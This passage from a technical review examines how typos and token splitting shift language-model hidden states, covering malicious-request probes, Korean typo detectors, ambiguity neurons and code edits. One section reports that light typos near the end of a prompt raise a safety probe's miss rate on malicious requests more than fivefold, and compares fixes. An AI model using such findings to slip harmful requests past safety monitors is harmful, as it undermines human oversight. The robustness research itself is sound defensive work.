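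The fading also depends on clean text following the typo. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character of a maths problem. In the one problem for which they plotted the similarity between the clean and noisy hidden states, it fell as the text went on. Because noise followed every character, there was no clean text in which the effect could fade.

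### Whether the models still understood

David and colleagues meant their judge test to show that the models still read misspelled prompts correctly. They took 50 ordinary instructions and 50 harmful requests, and generated replies from all three models to clean, lightly misspelled and heavily misspelled versions of each. The light version had three or four errors in typing, capitalization or punctuation, mostly near the end of the message. The heavy version had a typo in every second word.

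The judge's overall figures, 94.6% for understanding the same request and 76.6% for equivalent responses, average over these two very different conditions. The results for each model allow a separate calculation:

| Version | Same request understood | Equivalent response |
|---|---|---|
| Light slips | about 99% | about 88% |
| Typo in every second word | about 91% | about 66% |

Zenity Labs gives 76.6% as the figure for the light slips alone, which makes the models look less stable than they were.

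On the 294 pairs with harmful requests, the decision to refuse changed 27 times, 12 towards refusing and 15 towards complying, so typing errors didn't consistently make the models more or less cautious.

The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt should have given the same reply each time, and any difference within a pair came from the edit. The misspelling itself may not have been the cause, because the test didn't check whether replacing a correctly spelled word with a synonym has the same effect. That change might also have left 88% of replies equivalent and 12% different. Llama's and Gemma's replies also stopped after 200 tokens, so the judge couldn't consider later differences.

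None of the 594 pairs used the single typos from the rotation experiment. A single typo probably changes the replies less than three or four do, but the evidence that "behaviour holds" and the rotation angles come from different sets of edits.

### A classifier that reads one position

David and colleagues tested how these shifts affect a practical task, detecting malicious requests with a linear probe. They trained the probe on Llama's hidden state at the closing marker, using 168,440 correctly labelled, unaltered prompts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. They then tested it on other prompts from the same datasets, with and without the light typos.

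With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts in clean text and 85.4% in text with typos. The share it missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. The threshold was reset for the altered prompts, so an outdated threshold can't explain the drop in detection.

The AUC, a more common summary of the same results, shows little of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The median change in score was also about zero for both kinds of prompt. But the scores of one in twenty malicious prompts fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average shift, in scores or in degrees, would show little of such a large change in a small group of prompts.

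At the same position, a small neural network with 100 hidden units did no better than the linear probe. It lost 12.5 points, while the probe lost 12.0. This makes sense because both received the same shifted vector and neither was trained on misspelled text. A more flexible classifier can draw a more complicated boundary around the clean examples, but the added flexibility provides no information about where the misspelled ones will fall.

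David and colleagues conclude that a probe's performance depends on where it reads, not how it classifies. Their results suggest that the training data matter too. When they retrained the linear probe at the same position on examples with random combinations of slips, it detected 93.8% of malicious prompts in the altered text, recovering about 70% of the loss. So for most of the missed prompts, the vector still contained enough information to recognise the request, but the original probe had learned to use that information in a way that typing noise disrupted.

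Reading more positions worked better than retraining. A linear probe on the average of the last 16 hidden states lost 0.9 points, and three classifiers that used the whole message lost at most 0.5. Averaging helps because if one vector out of 16 moves by 8 units and the rest don't move, the average moves by only half a unit. With a typo in every second word, there's less unaffected text to average with, and the losses ranged from about 4 to 17 points, depending on how the classifier combined the positions.

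The single-position probe lost less in that heavy condition (6.9 points) than with the light slips (12.0), although far more of the text was wrong. The light slips were concentrated near the marker, the only place this probe reads, so the distance to the nearest error seems to matter more for it than the number of errors.

The most effective remedy was to read the hidden state slightly later. The software adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the hidden state at the end of that text, and then discards the text so that it doesn't affect the model's reply. A probe trained at this position detected 99.3% of malicious prompts in clean text and 98.7% in text with typos.

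David and colleagues attribute this to the shift fading with distance, which is probably only part of the explanation. Putting the added text in a separate system block, rather than inside the user's message, roughly halved the remaining rotation. The difference was about 9° for a single typo, which implies that about 9° remained, more than the 4.7° they had measured ten tokens after a typo in their main experiment. The prompts and typos may not be comparable, but the probe evidently did well even though the rotation hadn't disappeared. Detection in clean text also improved, from 97.4% to 99.3%, so the added text seems to make the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart with or without typos.

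All of these figures come from familiar kinds of data. When David and colleagues tested the original probe on datasets that they had left out of its training, its accuracy fell from above 99% to 77.5% before they added a single typo. On the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts, it detected only 38.9% of the malicious ones at the 1% setting, and the slips cost another 3.5 points. Reading after the added text raised the clean figure to 47.2%, but the slips then cost 4.5 points. So the near-complete recovery didn't carry over to unfamiliar data, where typos were in any case the smaller problem. (Some of these datasets had detection rates close to zero, which leaves little for a typo to take away.)

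Retraining may not always help as much as it did here. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden state at the statement's final token. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and trained a new classifier for each alteration, so each was tested on the kind of text it was trained on. On simple, unaltered statements, the classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the altered statements became less probable to the model, and this pattern held across four model families.

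A mismatch between training and test can't explain that fall, so truth must have become harder to read from the final token itself. The decline persisted even when Haller and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. But their trend combines typos with much bigger changes such as translation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an ordinary typo. Noise may also obscure whether a statement is true more easily than whether a message asks for something harmful.

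### Typos and retokenization during training

Retokenization allows a comparison without misspellings. Jain and colleagues used prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems in which the model must complete a function given its first line and a plain English description. They ran the prompts through versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They recorded the last-token hidden state in several layers.

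For the retokenized copies, they selected each token with a 50% chance and split the selected tokens into shorter ones from the vocabulary, choosing at random among all possible splits. For the misspelled copies, they put one wrong or doubled letter in about half of the tokens that contained letters. They put typos only in the English description, because a misspelled Python keyword would have broken the program. The description still had roughly one typo for every two words, many more than the single typos in the rotation experiment.

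Under retokenization, the average displacement and its variance both fell considerably during pretraining, then levelled off well above zero. The model came to represent different splits of the same text similarly, even though it had learned from text with the standard splits and was not instructed to treat others as equivalent.

A second experiment supports the idea that the model recovers the text rather than just ignoring the unusual tokens. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B a passage in scrambled segmentation, told it that the next text was identical, and measured how well it predicted the same passage in standard tokens. The average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual token) was about 2.5 without the scrambled copy and 0.06 with it, which correspond to typical probabilities of 8% and 94%. This ability also developed gradually over pretraining.

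As with typos, the final layer was the exception for retokenization, because its average displacement grew during training. According to Jain and colleagues, only RMSNorm separates this layer from the one before. A made-up example shows how RMSNorm could reverse a trend. Suppose that early in training the last-token vector has length 50 and the displacement has length 10, and that later the lengths are 20 and 6. The displacement shrinks, but it rises from 20% to 30% of the vector's length. If all of RMSNorm's gains are 1 and the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm rescales each vector to length 64, so the displacement after normalization grows from about 13 to about 19.

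If something like this happened in OLMo, part of the apparent improvement in the other layers would just be a change of scale. The gains may also have grown during training and enlarged the displacement in the final layer. Dividing each displacement by the length of the clean vector at the same checkpoint would help test these explanations, but Jain and colleagues report only the undivided lengths. They interpret the growth in the final layer as a sign that the model is still sensitive to segmentation when it makes its prediction, which fits with its answers still changing.

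The researchers tested the answers using a later version of the model, further trained to follow instructions. They made many altered copies of each HumanEval problem, generated one program from each copy, and counted how often at least one of the first $k$ programs passed all the tests. Misspelled copies did better than retokenized ones at every $k$. Both did worse than the usual method of randomly sampling several answers to the clean prompt.

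Retokenization, which leaves every letter intact, did more harm than misspelling half the words. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos vary the wording as well as the tokens, and so lead to more varied attempts, some of which succeed. But a direct comparison is risky because the typos were only in the English description, while retokenization seems to have covered the whole problem, including the function's name and arguments. Retokenized prompts also contained more tokens than the misspelled ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that splitting a word into unusual tokens is worse for a model than misspelling the same word.

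HumanEval results on retokenized prompts improved gradually during pretraining, then jumped along with results on normal prompts when the developers fine-tuned the model on example responses. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) likewise finds that instruction-tuned models handle unusual splits surprisingly well. According to that study, models without such tuning also capture the meaning of the text but fail to continue it fluently. Their hidden states could therefore contain the right information even when the output is poor.

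### Code with the same function and different tokens

Programmers can often add a space or rename a variable without changing what a program does, but either edit can change the tokens a good deal. In one example from *TokDrift*, the tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, it produces "." and " factorial" instead. A model that had mistranslated the program into another language translated it correctly after this edit.

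The study applied 24 such rules to Java and Python programs, six for naming styles and 18 for spacing, and gave nine models the original and edited versions. The models had to fix bugs, summarise code or translate it. Because edits can help as well as hurt, overall accuracy changed little, with each rule moving the nine-model average by between −2.9 and +0.3 percentage points. The share of edited programs whose output changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, is more informative. It averaged 9.3% for naming rules and 8.3% for spacing rules. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine, it was about 6% overall, though it reached 60% for one rule.

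Some of this seems to come from how names are split. When a naming rule changed the fragments within at least one name, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's result flipped for 10.8% of programs, compared with 6.6% when the fragments stayed the same. The two other large models showed similar gaps. However, the two groups contain different programs, and longer or harder programs may contain more names that split differently.

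*TokDrift* compares the hidden states of the last token in each altered stretch of code, before and after the edit, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their average cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose and mostly stabilised in the middle layers, and fell again at the last layer. The paper takes the low similarity at the input as evidence that the problem originates in the early embeddings, but it follows from the design, because the edits replace some tokens with others. The later rise is more interesting because it means that the layers use the surrounding code to bring the two versions closer.

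The fall at the end needn't be a failure, because the last layer's vector is mainly used to predict the next token, and code in an unusual style may well continue in that style. For example, a name in capitals with underscores makes similar names more likely later. A model that ignored the style would be worse at continuing the file.

Two spacing rules kept the similarity low even in the middle layers. One puts a space inside an empty pair of parentheses, and the other puts a space between a closing parenthesis and a dot. *TokDrift* links them to the rules that changed the models' results most often. The first is among the most disruptive rules in its results, but the paper doesn't name the second as one of them, and the second rule changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average. Both spaced forms are rare on GitHub, where they were at most about a thousandth as common as the normal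 ones. Rarity may therefore explain the unusual hidden states better than any effect on the output does.

The study also subtracts the original vectors from the edited ones in a middle layer and plots the differences in two dimensions. The differences cluster by rule, which suggests that each rule pushes the hidden state in a fairly consistent direction. Part of this clustering may be trivial, though, because a given spacing rule often leaves the same punctuation mark at the measured position.

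### Spelling, segmentation or both

*TokDrift* describes its edited programs as differing only in tokenization, but the characters differ too: there are extra spaces, capitals or underscores. Only retokenization leaves the text exactly as it was. The comparisons line up like this:

| Comparison | Letters or spaces change | Token count changes | Position of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| David and colleagues, rotation at the typo | Yes | No | The typo and the tokens after it |
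| David and colleagues, probe | Yes | Often | Closing marker or later |
| Jain and colleagues, retokenization | No | Yes | End of the prompt |
| Jain and colleagues, typos | Yes | Often | End of the prompt |
| *TokDrift* | Yes | Usually | End of each altered stretch |

The rotation experiment comes closest to isolating spelling, but it leaves out typos that split a word into more tokens. *Word Form Matters* (2025) handles these splits by comparing the original word's token with the last token of its scrambled version, much as *TokDrift* does with code. The last token is a sensible choice because it's the first position that can draw on the whole word. The two tokens still differ, though, so this comparison has the same problem as the comparison at the typo.

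The results also come in units that can't be converted into each other. David and colleagues report angles, Jain and colleagues report lengths on the model's own scale, and *TokDrift* reports cosines at a different position. Comparing the 4.7° with the displacement in OLMo therefore can't show whether spelling or segmentation matters more. Testing that directly would require the "Geotgia" control, a correct spelling split into as many pieces as the misspelling.

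Zhuo and colleagues come close to testing the effect of token splitting separately from that of added characters, though only for accuracy and not for hidden states. They gave Qwen3-30B school maths problems in which every character was its own token, and its accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%. When they also inserted an invisible character after each one, it fell to 43.4%. Most of the loss in that model therefore came from the added characters, not the splitting. The clean and noisy hidden states still had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in most layers, so a fairly high similarity does not guarantee a correct answer.

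Inserted junk disrupts a prompt much more than a few wrong letters do, and how much of the harm comes from splitting words also depends on the model. Splitting alone lowered Qwen3-32B's score by less than three points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 82.8% to 69.6% and Qwen3-0.6B's from 58.9% to 24.0%. In small models like the latter two, a typo that breaks up a word could do much of its harm by changing the tokens, even if the wrong letter itself would have had little effect.

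## Classifiers trained to recognise typos and ambiguity

David and colleagues trained their probe to flag malicious requests, and typos made it less accurate. Researchers have also trained probes to recognise typos, or to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. These probes often score above 90%, but it's harder to work out what they respond to, because typos and ambiguity usually change the text in simpler ways too. A misspelled prompt tends to have more tokens than its clean version, and an ambiguous question tends to be shorter than a clear one.

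### Training and scoring a probe

To train a typo probe, researchers record the last-token hidden state $h$ of many clean prompts, which they label 0, and many misspelled prompts, which they label 1. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns each vector into a probability that the prompt is misspelled:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to reduce the quantity

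$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left[y_n \ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\right] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $y_n$ is the label of prompt $n$. The sum penalises confident mistakes. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, then $p$ is about 0.88, which costs 0.13 for a misspelled prompt and 2.13 for a clean one. The last term penalises large weights. Researchers often standardize each coordinate first, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a coordinate with a wide range could have a big effect through a tiny weight and escape most of the penalty.

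Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so with only a few hundred prompts, some choice of $w$ will nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's score on its training prompts therefore means very little, and researchers test it on prompts left out of training.

The AUC used earlier for the malicious-prompt probe is short for AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of misspelled prompts that the probe catches against the share of clean prompts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the share of misspelled–clean pairs in which the misspelled prompt has the higher score:

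$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of a misspelled prompt, $s_j$ is the score of a clean one, and ties count as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Suppose three misspelled prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The misspelled prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A classification threshold of 0.5 would still misclassify two of the six prompts.

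A classifier with an AUROC in the low 0.90s can still make many errors in use. If the scores of clean and misspelled prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 means that a threshold halfway between the two groups catches about 84% of misspelled prompts and wrongly flags about 16% of clean ones. If one prompt in ten contains a typo, more than 60% of the flagged prompts will be clean.

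### What a good score leaves open

A probe has its own weights, which the model never uses. The model's next layer applies different weights to the same vector, and its output may not depend on the combination of coordinates that the probe uses. For instance, a probe could detect from a hidden state that a prompt has an unusual number of tokens, even if that number doesn't affect the model's answer.

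A flexible enough probe may also work out the property by itself. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) used probes to look for the digits of an answer inside models that do arithmetic. One pattern disappeared at a later layer, and the study attributes that pattern to the probe partly solving the task. Linear probes are less prone to this because they only add up weighted coordinates, but a weighted sum can still combine several superficial clues.

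Testing a probe on a type of perturbation left out of its training helps narrow down what it has learned. A probe that has only learned to spot doubled letters, for example, should fail on swapped ones. Testing on a different dataset also helps, since prompts from one source often share a format or a set of topics. David and colleagues' probe lost far more accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than to typos. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar drop, from an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, for a detector that uses the hidden states of two models and is meant to identify false claims that both accept.

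Neither check rules out a superficial clue shared by every perturbation and dataset. To test for one, researchers can train the same kind of classifier on surface features alone, such as the number of characters, tokens and tokens per word. The misspelling "Geotgia" lengthens "What is the capital of the country Georgia?" from nine tokens to eleven, so a classifier with no access to the model might detect typos quite well. If the probe doesn't clearly outperform this classifier, there is little reason to think that the model represents misspelling as such.

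A stricter version of this baseline uses a network of the same design with random weights. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applies this to probes that classify short stories. The probes did much better on the trained network but still beat chance on the random one. Since the random network had learned nothing, their above-chance accuracy there came from the words of the story.

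### Five kinds of Korean typo

Lee and Lee ran the first two checks on typos. They applied five kinds of typo at five intensities to KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean exams, producing 875,750 altered questions. They tested two models from LG AI Research (EXAONE-3.5 with 2.4 and 7.8 billion parameters), A.X-3.1-Light from SK Telecom, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

The table below lists each typo's Fisher score and AUROC, averaged over the four models. The AUROCs come from probes trained without examples of that typo.

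| Typo | Usual result | Fisher score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with one from a nearby key | Often another valid syllable | 0.058 | 0.90 |
| Drop a syllable's final consonant | Always a valid syllable | 0.052 | 0.89 |
| Repeat a letter | A stray letter next to the syllable | 0.078 | 0.93 |
| Swap letters within a syllable | The syllable breaks into loose letters | 0.164 | 0.98 |
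| Delete a space | Two words run together | 0.009 | Not tested |

Dropping a final consonant turns *gamgi* ("a cold") into *gagi*, for example, and the new syllables are valid on their own. To check that the five error types were realistic, Lee and Lee compared them with a corpus of about 730,000 real typing and dictation errors and found that they covered 96.2% of it. The most common type, missing spaces, was involved in about half of the errors and left the weakest trace in the hidden states.

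Before training any probe, they compared the typo direction with the wrong-answer direction, to see whether misspelled questions simply look like questions the model can't answer. If $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a group, and the correct and wrong groups contain only clean questions, the two directions are

$$d_{\text{wrong}} = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}, \qquad d_{\text{typo}} = \mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$$

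The two directions may overlap, so for their plots they removed from the typo direction the part that is parallel to the wrong-answer direction:

$$d_{\perp} = d_{\text{typo}} - \frac{d_{\text{typo}} \cdot d_{\text{wrong}}}{\|d_{\text{wrong}}\|^2}\, d_{\text{wrong}}$$

In two dimensions, if $d_{\text{wrong}} = (2, 0)$ and $d_{\text{typo}} = (1, 3)$, then $d_{\perp} = (0, 3)$. The average misspelled question has moved 1 unit toward the wrong answers and 3 units perpendicular to that direction.

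The average misspelled question has to lie further along $d_{\perp}$, because Lee and Lee built that direction from the same average. But misspelled questions shifted this way whether the model got them right or wrong, which the construction did not guarantee. If typos only made questions look harder, the ones the model still answered correctly should have stayed close to the clean ones.

The plots don't include the angle between the two directions, so it's hard to say how much of a typo's effect points toward wrong answers. The wrong-answer direction is also imprecise because the "correct" group includes some questions that the model didn't know but guessed correctly. On a four-choice question, a guess is right a quarter of the time.

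### Detecting unseen typos

Lee and Lee trained the probes on the 176 general knowledge questions they had used to choose the layer. They left out one of the four kinds of letter typo at a time, added an equal number of misspelled questions from the other three kinds, and fitted a logistic regression to the 352 hidden states. They then tested each probe on KMMLU questions with the kind of typo they had left out, so both the questions and the type of error were new to it.

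The mean AUROC over the four typos ranged from 0.905 for Qwen3-4B to 0.943 for A.X-Light, which is a good result for so little training data. The AUROC depended strongly on how many syllables were altered. At the lowest intensity, where a 40-syllable question would have about two altered syllables, it was between 0.79 and 0.85. At the highest intensity, where a quarter of the syllables were altered, it was at least 0.98 for every model.

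Lee and Lee take the result at the lowest intensity as evidence that the probe responds to the typos themselves. They argue that a probe detecting general incoherence should fail there, since a question with one or two typos still makes sense. This is a reasonable argument against the incoherence explanation, but it doesn't address whether the probe relies on surface features, and they report no baseline that uses only those features.

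Such a baseline would matter most for the two typos that are easiest to detect. Repeated and swapped letters leave loose letters in the text, which ordinary Korean seldom contains, so a short script that searches for them might match the probe's AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98. The other two typos usually produce valid syllables, and the most likely clue to them is that odd combinations of syllables split into more tokens. The probe's AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on these typos would be more convincing if compared with the score of a classifier given only the number of tokens per syllable.

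Lee and Lee excluded deleted spaces from the probe experiment because they left such a weak trace in the hidden states. They suggest that the tokenizer partly recovers the word boundaries before the text reaches the model's layers, which fits with accuracy staying close to its level on clean text. A probe can work despite a low Fisher score, as it did for dropped consonants in Qwen3-4B, but that model's score for deleted spaces was even lower, at 0.001.

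### Using the probe to trigger step-by-step reasoning

Lee and Lee then used the probe to decide when a model should reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). This often improves answers, but in their setup it takes up to 1,024 tokens per question, compared with at most 8 for a direct answer. Their method, Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought, prompts the model to reason this way only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximised the share of typos caught minus the share of clean questions wrongly flagged.

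Here is the accuracy on KMMLU in percent. The misspelled columns average the four kinds of letter typo over all intensities.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, probe decides | Clean, always reasons | Misspelled, direct | Misspelled, probe decides | Misspelled, always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 46.6 |
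| A.X-Light | 49.5 | 49.6 | 57.1 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 50.6 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 48.5 |

On misspelled questions, the probe kept most of the benefit of reasoning on every question while shortening the average output by about 37% (from 26% for EXAONE-2.4B to 49% for A.X-Light). Simpler remedies helped little. Correcting the text first with a Korean grammar model lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with replaced letters, and warning the model about possible typos without letting it reason made Qwen3-4B perform worse.

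In the table, step-by-step reasoning also helped on clean questions, and for three of the four models it helped at least as much there as on misspelled ones. A.X-Light, for example, gained 7.6 points on clean questions and about 6 on misspelled ones. The presence of a typo may therefore not be a good guide to where using a limited number of tokens would raise accuracy most.

Lee and Lee compared the probe with a random router, which sent the same number of questions to step-by-step reasoning in each typo condition but picked them by chance. The probe's advantage was negligible at the lowest typo intensity (between −0.09 and 0.27 points) and grew to between 0.77 and 2.28 points at the highest. They used only the 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly without typos, so that any gain had to come from undoing the damage of typos. This leaves out questions on which reasoning helps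 for other reasons, so the advantage over random choice could be smaller or absent on the full set.

The accuracy figures also give a rough estimate of the probe's false alarm rate. On clean questions, EXAONE-2.4B gained 0.7 of the 3.3 points available from reasoning. If the benefit is spread evenly over questions, the probe flagged about a fifth of the clean ones. For the other three models, the same estimate gives 3% or less.

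False alarms seem to have been more common when Lee and Lee applied the same probes and thresholds to HRM8K, a set of 8,011 maths problems in Korean. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean problems rose from 34.0% to 37.7% with the probe, and to 42.2% with reasoning every time. These figures suggest that the probe flagged nearly half of the clean problems, which it was supposed to leave alone. The threshold was chosen on a small set of general knowledge questions and may not suit mathematical text.

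### Ambiguous and clear questions

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The questions came from two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. For AmbigQA, human annotators identified questions with several plausible readings and rewrote them for each reading. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" In SituatedQA, the ambiguous questions lack a time or a place. One example is "Who was the president in 1989?", which is paired with the same question with "in Russia" added.

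Each ambiguous question is paired with a clear version on the same topic, so a probe can't succeed by learning, for example, that ambiguous questions tend to be about sport. But the clear version is usually longer and contains more names, dates and places.

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 questions of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens at layer 14 instead of taking the last one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that an average can recover information that no single position retains. Because Zhang and colleagues used an average, their results don't show whether the last token's hidden state reflects ambiguity.

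They then looked for the coordinates that mattered most, which they call neurons. They ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe, added random noise to the top few, and chose the number at which the probe's accuracy fell most. This left one coordinate each for Mistral and Gemma and three for Llama, and they were the same in both datasets. A probe trained on these coordinates alone did nearly as well as one trained on thousands:

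| Model | Coordinates chosen | Accuracy with all coordinates (AmbigQA / SituatedQA) | Accuracy with the chosen ones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 93.3% / 94.1% | 90.3% / 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 90.7% / 95.4% | 88.6% / 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 95.3% / 97.1% | 92.0% / 96.9% |

Existing methods, most of which ask the model whether a question is ambiguous, reached between 47% and 62% on the same questions. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on 800 labelled examples from the same dataset. The results still suggest that the models' hidden states separate ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones much better than their replies do.

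Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested the probes on 1,000 mostly unambiguous questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and the probes classified between 88.7% and 98.5% of them as clear.

### Could the ambiguity neurons measure length?

It's surprising that a single coordinate is enough to recognise something as abstract as ambiguity. The coordinate may instead be tracking sentence length, which is simpler and which averaged hidden states can contain. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) used averaged vectors from BERT, an older language model, to estimate the number of words in a sentence, and found that closing tokens such as the full stop contributed most to the estimate.

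There is a more specific reason to doubt Mistral's ambiguity neuron. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates take extremely large values at a few tokens, typically the first one in the prompt. In one model the largest value was about 10,000 times the median. These values stay nearly the same regardless of the input. In Mistral-7B they occur at coordinate 2070, the same coordinate that Zhang and colleagues identify as the ambiguity neuron.

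Averaging a coordinate over all tokens would turn it into a measure of length if it were large only at the start-of-text token. Suppose its value is 400 there and roughly zero everywhere else. Counting the start token, "What is the capital of Georgia?" has eight tokens, so the average is about 50. "What is the capital of the country Georgia?" has ten, so the average is about 40. A threshold of 45 would separate the ambiguous question from the clear one, even though the coordinate has the same value at every token they share.

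The accuracy of the ambiguity probes rose in the first few layers and levelled off before layer 5. That is early for a model to detect that a question has two readings, but it fits this explanation, because the massive values also appear early. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced them to layer 2 in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and found them at an initial start-of-text token in every model family they tested. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-7B the start token's vector is unusually long from the beginning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that such values persist through the middle layers and disappear near the end.

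This is still a hypothesis. The matching coordinate is established only for Mistral, and Zhang and colleagues report no length baseline that would settle the question. For the hypothesis to hold, length alone would have to separate the questions very well, since the single Gemma coordinate reached 96.9% on SituatedQA. A single coordinate can also carry information about a task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that a threshold on one unusually large coordinate could nearly match the full performance of several older models, though those models had already been trained on the task.

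The transfer tests don't show which explanation is right. Clear questions are longer than ambiguous ones in both datasets, so a length detector would also transfer. Quiz questions tend to be long too, so a length detector would probably label most of TriviaQA as clear.

A better test would hold length constant. "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "What is the capital of France?" have the same number of tokens, but only the first is ambiguous. A second test would add length without changing the ambiguity, as in "What is the capital of Georgia, please tell me?" A probe that has learned to detect ambiguity should separate the first two questions and give the padded one about the same score as the original Georgia question. Researchers could also run both tests on the last-token hidden state, which is not averaged over tokens.

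### Changing the ambiguity neurons

Zhang and colleagues also changed the coordinates to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. They found the main direction along which hidden states differed between clear questions and ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained (by refusing or asking for clarification). They then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden states for 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly. In one version they changed only the chosen coordinates, and in another they changed all of them. GPT-4.1 judged whether the new replies were abstentions.

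Changing three coordinates made Llama abstain on 52.0% of the AmbigQA questions, compared with 62.8% when the whole vector was changed. Changing a single coordinate made Mistral abstain on 18.0% and Gemma on 13.2%, compared with 68.8% and 53.6% for the whole vector. Pushing the same coordinates the opposite way turned between 16.6% and 56.2% of abstentions into direct answers.

So these coordinates influence whether the model answers, but this doesn't show that they represent ambiguity. The direction came from comparing abstentions with clear questions, so it may mostly capture the tendency to abstain. Some examples suggest this. When asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, Gemma gave a name before the change and afterwards replied that it had no access to real-time information. Such a reply counts as a proper abstention under the judge's instructions, but it doesn't mention ambiguity.

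Changing massive values can also damage a model's performance. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their usual averages changed almost nothing, which suggests that the model depends on the values being present but not on their small variations from prompt to prompt. If Mistral's coordinate 2070 works the same way, shifting it could disrupt the model's answers whether or not the question is ambiguous.

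Applying the same push to clear questions would help distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues checked only that their probe seldom mistakes clear questions for ambiguous ones, since their method applies the push only when the probe classifies a question as ambiguous. If the push also made a model decline to answer a clear question, such as what the capital of France is, the coordinates would be controlling abstention, and the link with ambiguity would come from the choice of questions.

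## Attention heads and neurons that respond to typos

A probe can detect a typo from the hidden state, but it doesn't show which parts of the model responded to the typo or whether they helped. Researchers look for these parts among the attention heads, which carry information between positions, and the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Even a small model has over a hundred heads, so many studies average over them, which can hide the change that a typo causes.

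### What head averaging can mean

Hidden states have no head dimension. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) write one token's hidden state at one layer as a vector of $d$ numbers, and that token's attention weights as a table with a row for each head and a column for each position. "Head-averaged hidden states" must therefore be averages of something else, which could be any of three quantities.

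One option is to average the attention weights of the $H$ heads in a layer:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

This gives a single attention map for the layer, in which each row still sums to 1. It requires the attention weights, which fast inference software often doesn't store.

Another is to average what the heads output before the output projection, the matrix $W_O$ that converts their results to the size of the residual stream:

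$$\bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^{(h)}, \qquad z_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, each of a layer's 32 heads outputs 128 numbers. The model multiplies each head's output by a separate block of $W_O$, so the fifth numbers from two heads affect the residual stream differently, and their average has no clear meaning.

The remaining option is to average the heads' contributions after the projection:

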